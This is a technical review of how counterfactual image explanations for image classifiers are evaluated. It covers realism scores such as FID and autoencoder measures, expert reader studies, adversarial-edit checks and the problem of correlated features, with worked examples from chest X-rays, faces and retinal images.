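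LVS compares each edit with its own original, as a paired t-test does, and doesn't use real images with the same classifier output. It therefore doesn't measure how much the lipstick should change when makeup is added. It also ignores the direction of the change, so removing lipstick counts as much as adding it.

The same classifiers could support an output-matched comparison. Suppose the lipstick classifier detects lipstick in 80% of real photographs with a high makeup output, but in only 50% of images edited to reach that range. If the classifier is equally reliable on both sets, the edits add too little lipstick. It may not be equally reliable, because a classifier trained on celebrity photographs could rely partly on eye makeup to detect lipstick.

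### What a named feature can and can't settle

A developer who sees a difference of 0.06 in the cardiothoracic ratio knows to look at heart size, and a radiologist can check the difference on the images. An FID of 137 doesn't identify a feature to examine. A familiar unit also makes it easier to choose the margin for an equivalence test. If radiologists considered a difference of 0.02 harmless, the 2021 edits into the high range would clearly fail, because the 95% interval for their difference from real images runs from 0.04 to 0.07.

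But the test covers only the features on the list. Singla and colleagues report that their generator sometimes loses small details such as breasts, and an X-ray can lose these without changing its cardiothoracic ratio. For some diseases, it's also hard to list the features. Singla and colleagues found no single measurement for edema, fluid in the lungs, because it can look quite different from one patient to the next.

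Specialists can extend the list of features to measure by examining the edits first. *Explaining counterfactual images* (Traynis, 2023) describes physicians identifying medically meaningful features in edited dermatology images to audit classifiers. In *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), radiologists judged whether the changes in edited chest X-rays were clinically relevant. This can reveal a change nobody had thought to measure, but a specialist's judgement that a change is relevant doesn't establish that its size matches what is seen in real patients.

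Another option is to start from a bank of medical phrases. *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (2024) searches for the phrases that best account for a change in a classifier's output. For a change from "no finding" to cardiomegaly, the top phrases included increased cardiac diameter and increased cardiothoracic ratio. The study also compared its phrases with features that radiologists had marked in counterfactual X-rays. This supports measuring heart width, but the width in the edits still has to be compared with the width in real X-rays.

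Testing more features produces more false alarms. With 40 face labels and a 5% threshold for each, about two tests would find a difference by chance even if the edits were perfect. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests prevents most of these false alarms, but then each test needs more images to detect a real fault.

A t-test compares only averages. If an explainer gave half its edits a cardiothoracic ratio of 0.46 and the other half 0.66, their average would be 0.56, the same as for the real high-output X-rays in the 2021 study. A t-test would show no difference, even though half the edited hearts would be of normal width and half would be greatly enlarged. With enough images, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would detect this, because it compares the shares of real and edited images that fall below each value of the ratio.

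## Judging one edited image at a time

A doctor who wants to know why the classifier called an X-ray abnormal looks at one edit, or at most a few. The distances and tests described so far give one result for hundreds or thousands of edits and don't identify the bad ones.

A few bad edits may not change the result, because rare faults hardly affect the averages. Suppose an explainer makes 1,000 edits into the low range of the heart example, where the standard deviation is 1. In 997 of them the hearts vary exactly as real ones do, but in the other three the heart is five standard deviations too wide. These three raise the mean by 0.015 and the standard deviation by 0.037, so the squared distance from the real X-rays is about 0.0016. This is less than the distance of about 0.003 that chance alone produces between two sets of 1,000 real X-rays, so the set passes. But a doctor who gets one of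 the three would see a hugely enlarged heart presented as normal.

### Two scores from autoencoders

An autoencoder, which compresses an image and then rebuilds it, works well on images like those in its training set and badly on others, so its error is a rough measure of how unusual an image is. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, used this to define two scores for a single edit x′:

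IM1 = ‖x′ − A_new(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − A_old(x′)‖² + ε)

IM2 = ‖A_new(x′) − A_all(x′)‖² / (‖x′‖₁ + ε)

A_new is an autoencoder trained only on the class the edit should enter, A_old only on the class it came from, and A_all on every class. ‖x′‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel values, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Lower is better for both IM1 and IM2. An IM1 below 1 means A_new reconstructs the edit more accurately than A_old does. A low IM2 means A_new and A_all produce nearly the same reconstruction, which Van Looveren and Klaise take as a sign that the edit fits the new class.

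In the paper's example, the query images are handwritten fives. One edit, which the classifier labels a three, still looks like a five and has an IM1 of 1.81. Another looks like a proper six and has an IM1 of 1.04. Across 1,500 edits per method, the mean IM1 was 1.56 for a plain search and 1.10 for the best version of the paper's own explainer, which steers edits towards typical examples of the new class. A mean above 1 suggests that even these edits often still fitted the old class better. But the results don't include scores for real digits of the new class, so it's hard to know what a good value would be.

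Later tests of the two scores, IM1 and IM2, disagree. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) compared real digits of the target class with random images from EMNIST, a different collection of handwritten characters. IM1 differed significantly between the two groups, but IM2 didn't. *DA-DGCEx* (2021) instead gives examples in which IM2 ranked two edits correctly, while IM1 was much better for the less realistic one. The EMNIST test is stronger evidence because nobody had to judge which images were realistic, whereas the edits that *DA-DGCEx* described as more realistic came from its own method.

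Hvilshøj and colleagues found individual images that IM1 and IM2 misrank. IM2 was better for an almost completely black image than for a legible eight, presumably because any autoencoder can reconstruct a black image, so the reconstructions from A_new and A_all hardly differ. IM1 was twice as good for a one turned into a seven as for a one turned into a zero, although the two edits looked about equally realistic.

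On celebrity faces, where the edits add or remove makeup, the scores hardly distinguish the three explainers.

| Explainer | IM1 | 100 × IM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Search guided by typical examples | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Invertible network | 1.03 | 0.53 |

The invertible network's edits looked by far the most realistic, but the network comes last on both scores. An autoencoder trained on faces with makeup can probably rebuild a face without makeup almost as well as one with it, which would keep IM1 close to 1 whatever the explainer does. Tiny adversarial changes also add almost nothing to the reconstruction error, even if the autoencoder fails to reproduce them at all.

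Researchers can't safely copy a cut-off for acceptable edits from one paper to another, because the scores depend on pixel scaling. For the same digit edits, the invertible network's IM2 score (times 100) was 0.17 with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 and 1.47 with values from 0 to 1.

Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend using IM1 only as an average over many images. On digits, the invertible network had the best average, 0.88, while both searches averaged 0.99. But an average doesn't help a doctor decide whether to trust a particular edit, which is what a score for single images was meant to do.

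### Why a probable image can be unrealistic

Some generative models can compute a probability P(x) for any image, so researchers could train one on real X-rays and reject edits with low probability. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, uses the example of a nearly fair coin to argue that probability is the wrong measure.

If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. It is about 330 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 510 heads. Still, anyone who saw 1,000 heads in a row would suspect a trick. We expect to see a sequence with close to 510 heads because there are so many of them, even though each one is less probable than 1,000 heads.

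Theis notes that models of natural images similarly generally give a high probability to an image that is the same colour everywhere. An explainer that looked for the most probable edit would therefore tend to smooth away real texture. Theis also mentions a popular method for creating 3D scenes that pushes them towards high probability under a diffusion model. Its scenes came out blurry without an additional correction.

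One could instead require an edit's probability to be typical of real images, neither too low nor too high. This test would reject the 1,000 heads from the 51% coin. With a fair coin, however, every sequence of ten flips has the same probability, so ten heads in a row would pass along with all the others.

According to Theis, both measures fail because they assume that the image came from the distribution P, which is the very thing in doubt. The alternative is to ask whether some simpler process explains the image better:

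U(x) = −log P(x) − K(x)

K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs x. A low U means the image is realistic. For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, −log P(x) is 1,000 bits for every sequence. A random-looking sequence has no description much shorter than itself, so K is also about 1,000 and U is about 0. A program that prints 1,000 heads might need only 50 bits, which would give a U of 950.

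No program can compute K for every image, so Theis offers U as an ideal for judging practical methods. The size of a compressed file is a crude substitute for K. Generative models trained on one collection of images sometimes give a higher probability to images from a different collection. Serrà and colleagues, whom Theis cites, almost eliminated this problem by subtracting the size of the compressed file. Their result is encouraging, but they were detecting images of the wrong kind, and compression may not detect a slightly smeared heart border. Theis leaves open whether such a score could withstand an explainer that optimises against it.

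*The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) develops the idea for image compression. Its standard for realism covers every test a computer could carry out, and it proves that a compression method can meet this standard and still reach a theoretical limit on efficiency. This supports U as a definition, but the paper's combined test can't be computed either, so it doesn't provide a score for a real X-ray.

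If an explainer gives every patient the same textbook heart, each edit could look real by itself, so even a perfect score for single images couldn't detect the problem. Theis therefore also defines a version of U that scores several images at once. As the number of images grows, the average of this score approaches a distance between two distributions. Human raters fall between judging single images and comparing distributions, since they remember some of the images they have already seen.

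### Nearest neighbours and real-or-edited classifiers

Another approach measures how far an edit's features are from those of the nearest real images in the same output range, excluding the query image. Measuring each real X-ray the same way shows which distances are typical. If only 20 of 1,000 real X-rays are farther from their nearest neighbours than the edit is from its own, the edit is unusual.

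An edit can also be suspiciously close to its neighbours. Suppose the 2,048 features are independent, each with a variance of 1. The squared distance between two real images is then about 2 × 2,048 = 4,096, but the squared distance from an edit with the average value on every feature to each real image is only about 2,048. That edit would have closer neighbours than any real X-ray, although no real patient is average in every respect. A check should therefore flag unusually small distances as well as large ones.

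Explainers that pull edits towards an average may do well on a nearest-neighbour check just because their edits are bland. Van Looveren and Klaise, for example, encode real images that the classifier puts in the new class, take the five nearest to the query image and pull the edit towards the average of their codes.

Unusual patients cause the opposite problem. If someone has a severely curved spine, a correct edit keeps the curve and so is far from all other X-rays. The query image was far from them too, so its distance to its neighbours is a fairer standard for that patient.

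A classifier trained to separate real images from edited ones also gives an output for each image. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) tests such classifiers on chest X-rays, with the threshold set to flag about 5% of real images. The main classifier flagged roughly that share of real images, all 1,000 images from one generator, and about 93% of those from another. These images were generated whole, and edits that keep most of a real X-ray may be harder to detect. A classifier that flags every image from a generator also doesn't help separate that generator's good images from its bad ones.

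### What specialists notice

In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) tested edits that explain a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers, two of whom co-wrote the paper, saw three photographs of the retina at a time, for up to 20 seconds, and had to find the one that was edited. The other two were real, and all three showed the same class, either healthy or diseased.

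Participants found edits made with a diffusion model in 36.3% of trials (95% interval 31.7% to 41.1%). Guessing would give 33.3%. If participants guessed whenever they didn't recognise the edit, they recognised about 4% of the edits, or about 12% at the upper end of the interval. Edits made with an older method that doesn't use a generative model were much easier to spot. The ophthalmologists found them 90.4% of the time, and the AI researchers 80.6%. Some of these edits covered signs of disease with artificial-looking blood vessels.

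This is good evidence that the diffusion edits looked real, but only for edits that worked. Ilanchezian and colleagues excluded photographs that the classifier misclassified and edits for which its probability for the target class was 0.5 or less. All ten participants judged the same 40 diffusion edits, so the interval is probably too narrow for edits of new patients' photographs.

In a second test, five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 edited photographs as healthy or diseased. They agreed with the intended class for 81% of the real images and 78% of the edits (p = 0.6). Ilanchezian and colleagues conclude that the edits contain clinically meaningful changes. That is plausible, but the interval for the difference is wide enough that the true figure for the edits could be about 64%. The test also used only edits that more than five participants had judged to be real in the first test.

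The explainer was less convincing on optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. Experts could spot the edits more often than by chance. An earlier study, *Exploring Healthy Retinal Aging with Deep Learning*, suggests how they may have done so. Five ophthalmologists sorted real OCT scans from scans that a GAN had edited to change the person's apparent age or sex, and averaged 76.6% correct. Two of them scored 98% and 94%, while the other three averaged about 64%. The top two relied largely on the background behind and in front of the retina. All five found the retinal layers highly realistic. An edit can therefore fail a real-or-fake test because of an area unrelated to the explanation.

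Ratings give more detail than a choice between real and fake, but they need real images for comparison. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026) cut marked lesions out of mammograms and had a diffusion model fill the gaps with healthy tissue, in order to train classifiers rather than explain one. A radiologist with more than 35 years of experience rated 70 edits and 30 real healthy mammograms for realism on a five-point scale, without knowing which were which. The edits scored slightly lower, but the real mammograms also often got only 2 or 3, partly because the dataset has low contrast and cropped images. Without the real images, the edits' middling ratings would have looked like a failure of the generator.

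Garcia and colleagues also had six radiologists rate 100 edits, with two or three ratings for each. Edits that replaced a larger area tended to get lower ratings. The FID of 10.1 for whole mammograms can't show this pattern, and it makes the edits look more realistic than they are because most of each image is unchanged. FID between only the edited patches and real healthy patches was 37.7, although scores for patches and whole images aren't strictly comparable.

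Specialists can also describe what an edit changed. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) showed three pathologists and a trainee 30 series of images in which bowel tissue gradually changed from healthy to cancerous or back. The raters ticked the features they saw in the first and last image of each series. When the edits moved towards healthy tissue, abnormal cell nuclei disappeared and cells resembling normal mucus-producing ones appeared. These descriptions are more useful for an explanation than a verdict of "real", but the raters knew which image was the original, so their expectations may have influenced what they ticked.

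*Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) has two readers assess each edited image without knowing which method produced it. They check whether the requested change is complete, whether anything else has changed and whether the image contains artefacts. An edit counts as valid only if it is usable and passes all three checks, and requests that produce no image count as failures. This standard is demanding, since only 66% of edits would be valid if 90% met each of the four conditions independently. The paper presents the result as a measure of whether edits look plausible and make the requested change, not of how a patient's body would really change.

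## Realistic edits that fail as explanations

An edit that a radiologist mistakes for a real X-ray can still be useless as an explanation. The classifier may not have changed its decision, the image may show a different patient, or the decision may have changed for a reason nobody can see in the picture. These faults don't necessarily make the edits less realistic, and some improve the realism score.

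### Edits that leave the decision unchanged

In the 2021 preprint by Singla and colleagues, CycleGAN's edits of enlarged hearts and the two other conditions looked realistic but often failed to flip the classifier's decision. Singla and colleagues also tested xGEM. "Low" and "high" again mean outputs below 0.2 and above 0.8.

| Condition | Explainer | FID, low | FID, high | Decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
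| Enlarged heart | Singla and colleagues | 166 | 137 | 91% |
| Enlarged heart | xGEM | 384 | 316 | 91% |
| Enlarged heart | CycleGAN | 30 | 56 | 43% |
| Fluid around the lungs | Singla and colleagues | 146 | 122 | 97% |
| Fluid around the lungs | xGEM | 347 | 355 | 97% |
| Fluid around the lungs | CycleGAN | 37 | 35 | 49% |
| Fluid in the lungs | Singla and colleagues | 149 | 102 | 98% |
| Fluid in the lungs | xGEM | 376 | 274 | 66% |
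| Fluid in the lungs | CycleGAN | 72 | 77 | 57% |

CycleGAN has the best FID in every group and the lowest flip rate for every condition. Its failed edits probably improve its FID, because an edit that stays in its starting range is compared with a set that includes its own original. But the flip rate alone doesn't determine the FID. For enlarged hearts, xGEM flips as many decisions as Singla and colleagues' explainer, but its FID is more than twice as high.

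The 2020 paper gives a cleaner comparison because only the training changes. Singla and colleagues trained ten versions of one explainer for a classifier that tells young faces from old ones. The training loss has a realism term, a classifier term and a reconstruction term, one for each of the paper's three requirements. The table shows seven of the ten versions. "Same person" is the share of edits that a face recognition network matches to the query image.

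| Change to the training loss | FID, present | FID, absent | FID, overall | Same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 74.4 | 53.4 | 72% |
| No classifier term | 66.2 | 66.2 | 44.9 | 99% |
| No realism term | 69.7 | 105.7 | 67.2 | 100% |
| Realism term × 10 | 89.4 | 105.2 | 63.0 | 83% |
| Realism term × 100 | 71.6 | 80.6 | 44.3 | 18% |
| Reconstruction term ÷ 100 | 63.0 | 78.6 | 61.6 | 6% |
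| No reconstruction term | 116.2 | 118.9 | 72.2 | 0% |

Removing the classifier term improves all three FIDs. Strengthening it worsens the overall score from 53.4 to 62.4 with 10 times the weight and to 71.2 with 100 times.

The results table doesn't include flip rates, so anyone choosing a version by FID could easily pick the one without the classifier term. That version's training never tests the edits on the classifier itself, though it may still flip some decisions because the generator receives the target output bin and the discriminator checks whether the image matches it.

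### Does flipping a decision cost realism?

In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested several existing methods and their own, Mirror-CFE. They found that methods with high flip rates tended to have worse FIDs and to change the image more.

Mirror-CFE works in the classifier's last feature layer, where the boundary between two classes is flat. It reflects the query image's features across this boundary. A generator then makes images from points on the line between the original features and their reflection. The table includes the first edit past the boundary and the edit at the reflection.

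| Method | Digits: FID | Digits: flipped | Clothing: FID | Clothing: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 1.96 | 2% | 5.65 | 19% |
| CEM | 2.71 | 3% | 13.77 | 10% |
| C3LT | 8.95 | 100% | 11.55 | 100% |
| PGD | 15.62 | 100% | 10.12 | 100% |
| ExpGAN | 26.22 | 100% | 14.72 | 99% |
| Mirror-CFE, first edit | 3.25 | 100% | 2.80 | 99% |
| Mirror-CFE, reflection | 3.20 | 100% | 4.40 | 99% |

On digits, the two methods with the best FIDs almost never change the decision. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the methods' good scores may come from adversarial edits. But most of the edits seem to be unsuccessful rather than adversarial, because an adversarial edit would change the decision.

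The trade-off is only a tendency among particular methods, and the same table contains exceptions. Mirror-CFE flips nearly every decision and has a low FID. On clothing, CEM has both a low flip rate and the second-worst FID.

Newer explainers have further weakened the idea that flipping a decision must make an image less realistic. The explainer in *MaskDiME* (2026) flips every decision on one set of celebrity faces and two sets of driving scenes. It has the best FID on the faces, while ACE's is slightly better on both sets of driving scenes. Zeng and colleagues report the best FID and split FID on four face tasks, with flip rates near 100%, and a flip rate of exactly 100% on their pacemaker task. These results come from the developers of each method.

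Some of the apparent trade-off may come from reference sets that favor small changes. Because any explainer can be run more or less aggressively, *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), which explains detectors of faked images, argues against comparing methods at a single setting. It varies each method's editing strength and plots FID against COUT, a score that is high when a small, concentrated edit causes a large change in the classifier's output. The better method has the higher COUT at the same FID, which here measures the amount of editing. A similar curve of flip rate against output-matched distance would show whether one explainer is better than another or only makes smaller edits.

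### Edits that show someone else

In the 2020 experiment, the version with the strongest realism term has the lowest overall FID of the ten, although most of its edits no longer show the same person. The version with a very weak reconstruction term has the lowest FID for "present", 63.0, but keeps the identity in only 6% of cases.

The version without any reconstruction term lost the person's identity and still didn't get a good FID. Multiplying the realism term by 10 raised the identity score to 83%, but multiplying it by 100 lowered the score to 18%, so the score doesn't change steadily with the strength of that term. Each version was trained only once, so some of these jumps may be due to chance.

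FID can't detect when an edit no longer shows the same patient, because shuffling the edits among the patients leaves the means and covariances it compares unchanged. Hvilshøj and colleagues point out that a good generator could therefore get an excellent FID while ignoring its input.

An explainer that returns a different, healthy patient's X-ray instead of an edit would pass almost every check described so far. If it picks at random from real X-rays with classifier outputs below 0.2, none of them in the reference set, it flips every enlarged-heart decision. The output-matched FID is the same as between two sets of real X-rays, and there is no difference for a permutation test to detect. A second classifier would usually classify the image as normal too. Only a measure that compares each edit with its own query image can detect this failure.

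For faces, that measure is usually a recognition network. Singla and colleagues also used latent space closeness, the share of query images that are closer to their own edit than to any other edit in a network's features. With 1,000 edits, the explainer that returns strangers would score about 0.1%. The version with the strongest realism term scores 75% on this measure but 18% on face recognition. Its edits apparently keep enough of each photograph, perhaps the pose or the background, to be matched with the right original, but often too little of the face to be recognized as the same person.

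An identity score of 100% isn't always the goal, because a correct edit can fail this test. Making someone look 40 years older, for example, changes the features that a recognition network uses. Of the six face classifiers in the 2020 paper, the age classifier has the lowest identity score, 72%, and the bangs classifier has the highest, 87%. An unchanged photograph passes perfectly, so the identity score should be reported with a flip rate.

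The 2021 preprint worked with X-rays, so it used foreign objects instead of faces. When a detector found metal hardware in the original X-ray, it also found hardware in 63% of the edits made by Singla and colleagues' explainer, but in only 32% when they trained the explainer with an ordinary pixel loss.

Average identity scores can also hide ruined images. Oueslati and colleagues run a face detector on every edit and count those in which it finds no face. An existing diffusion method had a flip rate of 99.8% and kept the identity in 95.1% of cases, but the detector found no face in 3.8% of its edits. Their own explainer reduced this to 2.4%, with a slightly lower flip rate and identity score.

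Sparsity measures address a milder version of the same fault, in which the person remains recognisable but too many features change. One common measure counts how many of the 40 face attributes in CelebA differ between the edit and its original. In their 2025 study, Bender and colleagues instead compare the largest change with the rest:

sparsity = 1 − (average change of the other attributes) / (largest change)

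If the score for "smiling" moves by 4 and the others move by 1 on average, the sparsity is 75%. If all the scores move equally, it is 0%. But an explainer that seldom flips the decision can also score well on sparsity. On a set of drawn squares, only 3.4% of ACE's edits flipped the decision, but those edits had a sparsity of 99.5%.

### Adversarial edits with good scores

An adversarial edit flips the decision, keeps the person's identity and changes almost no attributes, so it scores well on every measure described so far. Detecting it usually requires another network. In the second-classifier check by Hvilshøj and colleagues, a separately trained classifier must assign the edit to the same class as the classifier being explained. The check relies on the assumption that adversarial changes exploit quirks of one network, so another network won't respond to them. The percentages below cover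 only edits that flipped the first classifier's decision.

| Explainer | Digits: FID | Digits: accepted by second classifier | Faces: FID | Faces: accepted by second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 50 | 73% | 206 | 83% |
| Search guided by typical examples | 308 | 38% | 484 | 33% |
| Invertible network | 91 | 93% | 98 | 90% |

On digits, the gradient search gets a better FID score than the invertible network, although only the invertible network's edits are easy to read. The second classifier ranks the invertible network above the gradient search. The paper's text says both searches get better FID scores than the invertible network, but its table gives the guided search by far the worst score. On faces, FID and the second classifier rank all three methods in the same order.

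Weaknesses in this version of FID could explain the result on digits. The reference set was the whole test set, including the originals of the edits, and each edit had a randomly chosen target digit, so pooling can hide adversarial edits, as in the heart example. The features also came from a network identical to the one the two searches explain, which makes such edits harder to detect.

But FID got the order right on faces, even though the reference set and the network had the same weaknesses there. Hvilshøj and colleagues observe that FID is less vulnerable to tiny changes on the more complex images. They don't establish why, and two datasets aren't enough to predict what would happen on a third. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* explains that R-FID is meant to penalise such changes. But like FID, R-FID depends on its feature network.

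The same study shows that the second opinion can depend heavily on the network used. Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the pixels of the same digit edits and trained new networks for the new scale. Acceptance of the gradient search's edits fell from 73% to 48%, while acceptance of the invertible network's edits only fell from 93% to 92%. This is what one would expect if many of the search's edits relied on quirks of particular networks. The same explainer came out best across ten newly trained models, so the check was more reliable for ranking explainers than for measuring an absolute acceptance rate.

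Chowdhury and colleagues check edits without another network by blurring each one and rerunning the classifier being explained. They assume that blur erases faint pixel patterns but leaves visible shapes. On digits, ExpGAN's flip rate fell from 100% to 61% and C3LT's from 100% to 79%, while Mirror-CFE's stayed at 99%.

The blur test misses many adversarial edits, though. On images of blood cells, 99% of the edits made by PGD, a standard adversarial attack, were still classified as the target class after blurring. Blurring can also change an image's class by itself. REVISE's flip rate on digits rose from 2% to 15% after blurring.

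In Mirror-CFE, the edits with better FID were less informative. The method's first edits have the best FID on clothing and a 99% flip rate both before and after blurring, but the paper describes three of its four example images of these edits, for clothing and blood cells, as adversarial. The changes became visible in the edits at the reflection, but FID worsened from 2.8 to 4.4 on clothing and from 86 to 133 on blood cells.

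### Edits for an untrained classifier

A good explainer shouldn't produce meaningful edits for a classifier with random weights. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* tests this by editing 50 photographs from each of six ImageNet classes toward a related class, such as cheetahs toward leopards.

None of the edits flipped the untrained classifier's decision, but their FID was 1.18, within the range of 0.80 to 3.16 for the six trained classifiers. These values are small because the study uses only 64 Inception features, so they aren't comparable with the FIDs in other papers.

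Five trained classifiers put between 14% and 23% of these edits in the requested class because the explainer contains a helper network, an adversarially trained classifier. An ordinary classifier's gradient is noisy, so the explainer takes the helper's gradient and turns it until it lies within 30 degrees of the explained classifier's gradient. The helper has learned what a leopard looks like even when the explained classifier hasn't. Without the helper, the five classifiers put between 0% and 4% of the edits in the requested class.

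The paper recommends discarding every edit that fails to flip the explained classifier, which would remove all the edits in this case. But the helper also affects edits for trained classifiers. For ConvNeXt, an accurate modern network, other classifiers accepted 28% to 54% of the edits with the helper and 1% to 20% without it. Removing the helper reduced the flip rate much less, from 95% to 83%.

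The paper concludes that the helper is important for preventing adversarial edits. That is true of the pictures, but it doesn't settle which network they explain. If ConvNeXt's own gradient mostly produces changes that other classifiers don't recognise, a realistic leopard may tell us more about the helper than about ConvNeXt.

FID and the second classifiers also gave conflicting results when the adversarially trained network was the one being explained. Its edits had the highest acceptance, 66% to 76%, but the second-worst FID of the seven, worse than even the untrained classifier's. They changed the photographs the most, which worsens an FID computed against the query images.

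### Testing edits on a copy of the classifier

The non-adversarial rate, which Bender and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a copy of the explained classifier. They train a new network, from a different random start, to imitate the classifier's outputs. The copy should learn to respond to the same features without sharing the accidents of the original's weights. The rate is

(edits that flip both the classifier and its copy) / (edits that flip the classifier)

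They compared ACE, DiME, a faster version of DiME and their own explainer, SCE. All four use a diffusion model to keep their edits near the data manifold. In one task, a copyright tag often appears in the corner of photographs of smiling celebrities. In another, the classifier has to distinguish healthy from cancerous tissue. The last column multiplies the two rates to give the share of all attempts that flipped both networks.

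| Task | Explainer | Flipped | Non-adversarial rate | Flipped both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, with tag | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19% |
| Smiling, with tag | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11% |
| Smiling, with tag | FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 9% |
| Smiling, with tag | SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 94% |
| Tissue | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 16% |
| Tissue | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 41% |
| Tissue | FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 47% |
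| Tissue | SCE | 53.0% | 100% | 53% |

DiME flipped 88.5% of decisions in the first task, but only about one in eight of those edits also flipped the copy. On ordinary photographs without the tag, its non-adversarial rate was 91%, so a good result on one task doesn't carry over to another.

The last column matters because the non-adversarial rate ignores failed edits. On tissue, SCE leads FastDiME by 100% to 60% on the non-adversarial rate, but only by 53% to 47% when all attempts are counted. SCE also has an advantage in this test because it searches for edits on a smoothed copy of the classifier that its developers trained in a similar way, so its edits are likely to work on another copy.

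Keeping edits near the manifold still helps. When Bender and colleagues removed the diffusion model from SCE on the drawn squares, the non-adversarial rate fell from 96% to 41%. They argue, however, that correctly revealing the classifier's features matters more than image quality, and their main comparison doesn't include FID.

### When a second classifier misleads

A second classifier may have the same weakness as the first. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, the two most accurate networks, ConvNeXt and Swin, accepted each other's edits more often than the other classifiers did. Swin accepted 54% of the edits made for ConvNeXt, and the adversarially trained network accepted 28%. For edits made for Swin, ConvNeXt accepted 64% and the adversarially trained network 30%. ConvNeXt and Swin may respond to the same meaningless patterns. They may also be better at recognising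 small but real changes, since the adversarially trained network classifies only 58% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with about 87% for the other two.

Acceptance rates therefore need a baseline from real images. If a second classifier recognises only 60% of real leopards, expecting it to recognise 95% of edited ones is unreasonable. Using several different networks, as this study does, also makes the result less likely to depend on one shared weakness.

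The names of these measures can also be confusing. Oueslati and colleagues measure their "flip rate" with an external classifier, so it is closer to a second-classifier check than to the flip rate in most other papers. The original second-classifier check, by Hvilshøj and colleagues, counts how often the two classifiers agree. If researchers apply it to edits that failed to change the first classifier's prediction, an edit counts as a success when both classifiers still label the image a cheetah. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* therefore counts how often the second classifier chooses the target class.

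A second classifier can also reject a correct explanation. If the explained classifier relies on a pacemaker, the right edit removes the pacemaker and leaves the heart enlarged. A second classifier that relies on heart width will still classify the X-ray as abnormal, so the check will count the edit as adversarial even though it exposed a real flaw. The 2023 diffusion study similarly interprets its own low acceptance rates mainly as a reason to trust the explained classifiers less. But low acceptance alone doesn't show whether a classifier relies on a visible shortcut or a meaningless pixel pattern.

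A copy trained to imitate the explained classifier can help to distinguish adversarial edits from edits to features that the classifier uses, such as pacemakers. The copy should learn to respond to pacemakers, so it should accept a pacemaker edit that the independent classifier rejects. If both reject an edit, it is more likely to be adversarial. The copy can be wrong too, especially if it fails to learn a faint feature that the original uses.

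*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) checks the content of an edit more directly. The method changes one direction at a time in a large network's features and turns the result into an image. It counts an edit only if the image changes the prediction of the classifier being explained and the intended feature can be shown to have changed. For a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, 40 such edits involved a view down a railway track. Retraining the classifier with edits of the track raised its average accuracy across the groups with and without this view from 96.4% to 97.2%, which suggests that it had been relying on the track. A second classifier that used only the cars would have rejected those edits.

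## Correlated features: why a correct edit can fail and a misleading one pass

Pacemakers are more common in patients with enlarged hearts than in healthy people. Suppose a classifier responds only to the width of the heart. An edit that correctly explains an "enlarged" decision narrows the heart and leaves everything else alone, including any pacemaker. Pacemakers are then more common in the edited X-rays than in real X-rays with equally low outputs, so the output-matched comparison finds a difference. An explainer that also erases the pacemakers removes this difference, but it shows the doctor a change that doesn't affect the classifier.

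A better feature network or a larger sample doesn't solve this problem. Both make it more certain that the correct edits will fail.

### Two features, one of them unused

Suppose each image has two features, a and b. Across real images, both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The classifier uses only a. An explainer has to move images from a = −1, where the output is low, to a = +1, where it is high.

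Among real images with a given value of a, b has mean 0.8a and variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The query images, at a = −1, have a mean b of −0.8, and real images at a = +1 have a mean b of 0.8. An edit that changes only a leaves the mean of b at −0.8, so the edited images' squared Fréchet distance from the real images is (−0.8 − 0.8)² = 2.56. Also raising b by 1.6 reduces the distance to 0.

| Edit | Mean of a | Mean of b | Squared distance from real images at a = +1 |
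|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −1 | −0.8 | 6.56 |
| Only a | +1 | −0.8 | 2.56 |
| a, and b halfway | +1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| a and b | +1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The last three edits all flip the decision, but only the one with the worst score shows exactly what the classifier uses. Minimality favours the right edit here, because changing b makes the edit larger without affecting the output. But it also favours adversarial edits, so it can't replace the comparison with real images.

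More generally, let u be the features the classifier uses and v all the others. A correct edit changes u and leaves v as it was in the query images. The edits can match the target group only if

p(v | query group) = p(v | target group)

so the unused features must have the same distribution in both groups. Even that isn't quite enough, because the new values of u must also go with v as they do in real images. If wide hearts usually come with wide chests, for example, an edit has to give the widest hearts to the patients with the widest chests.

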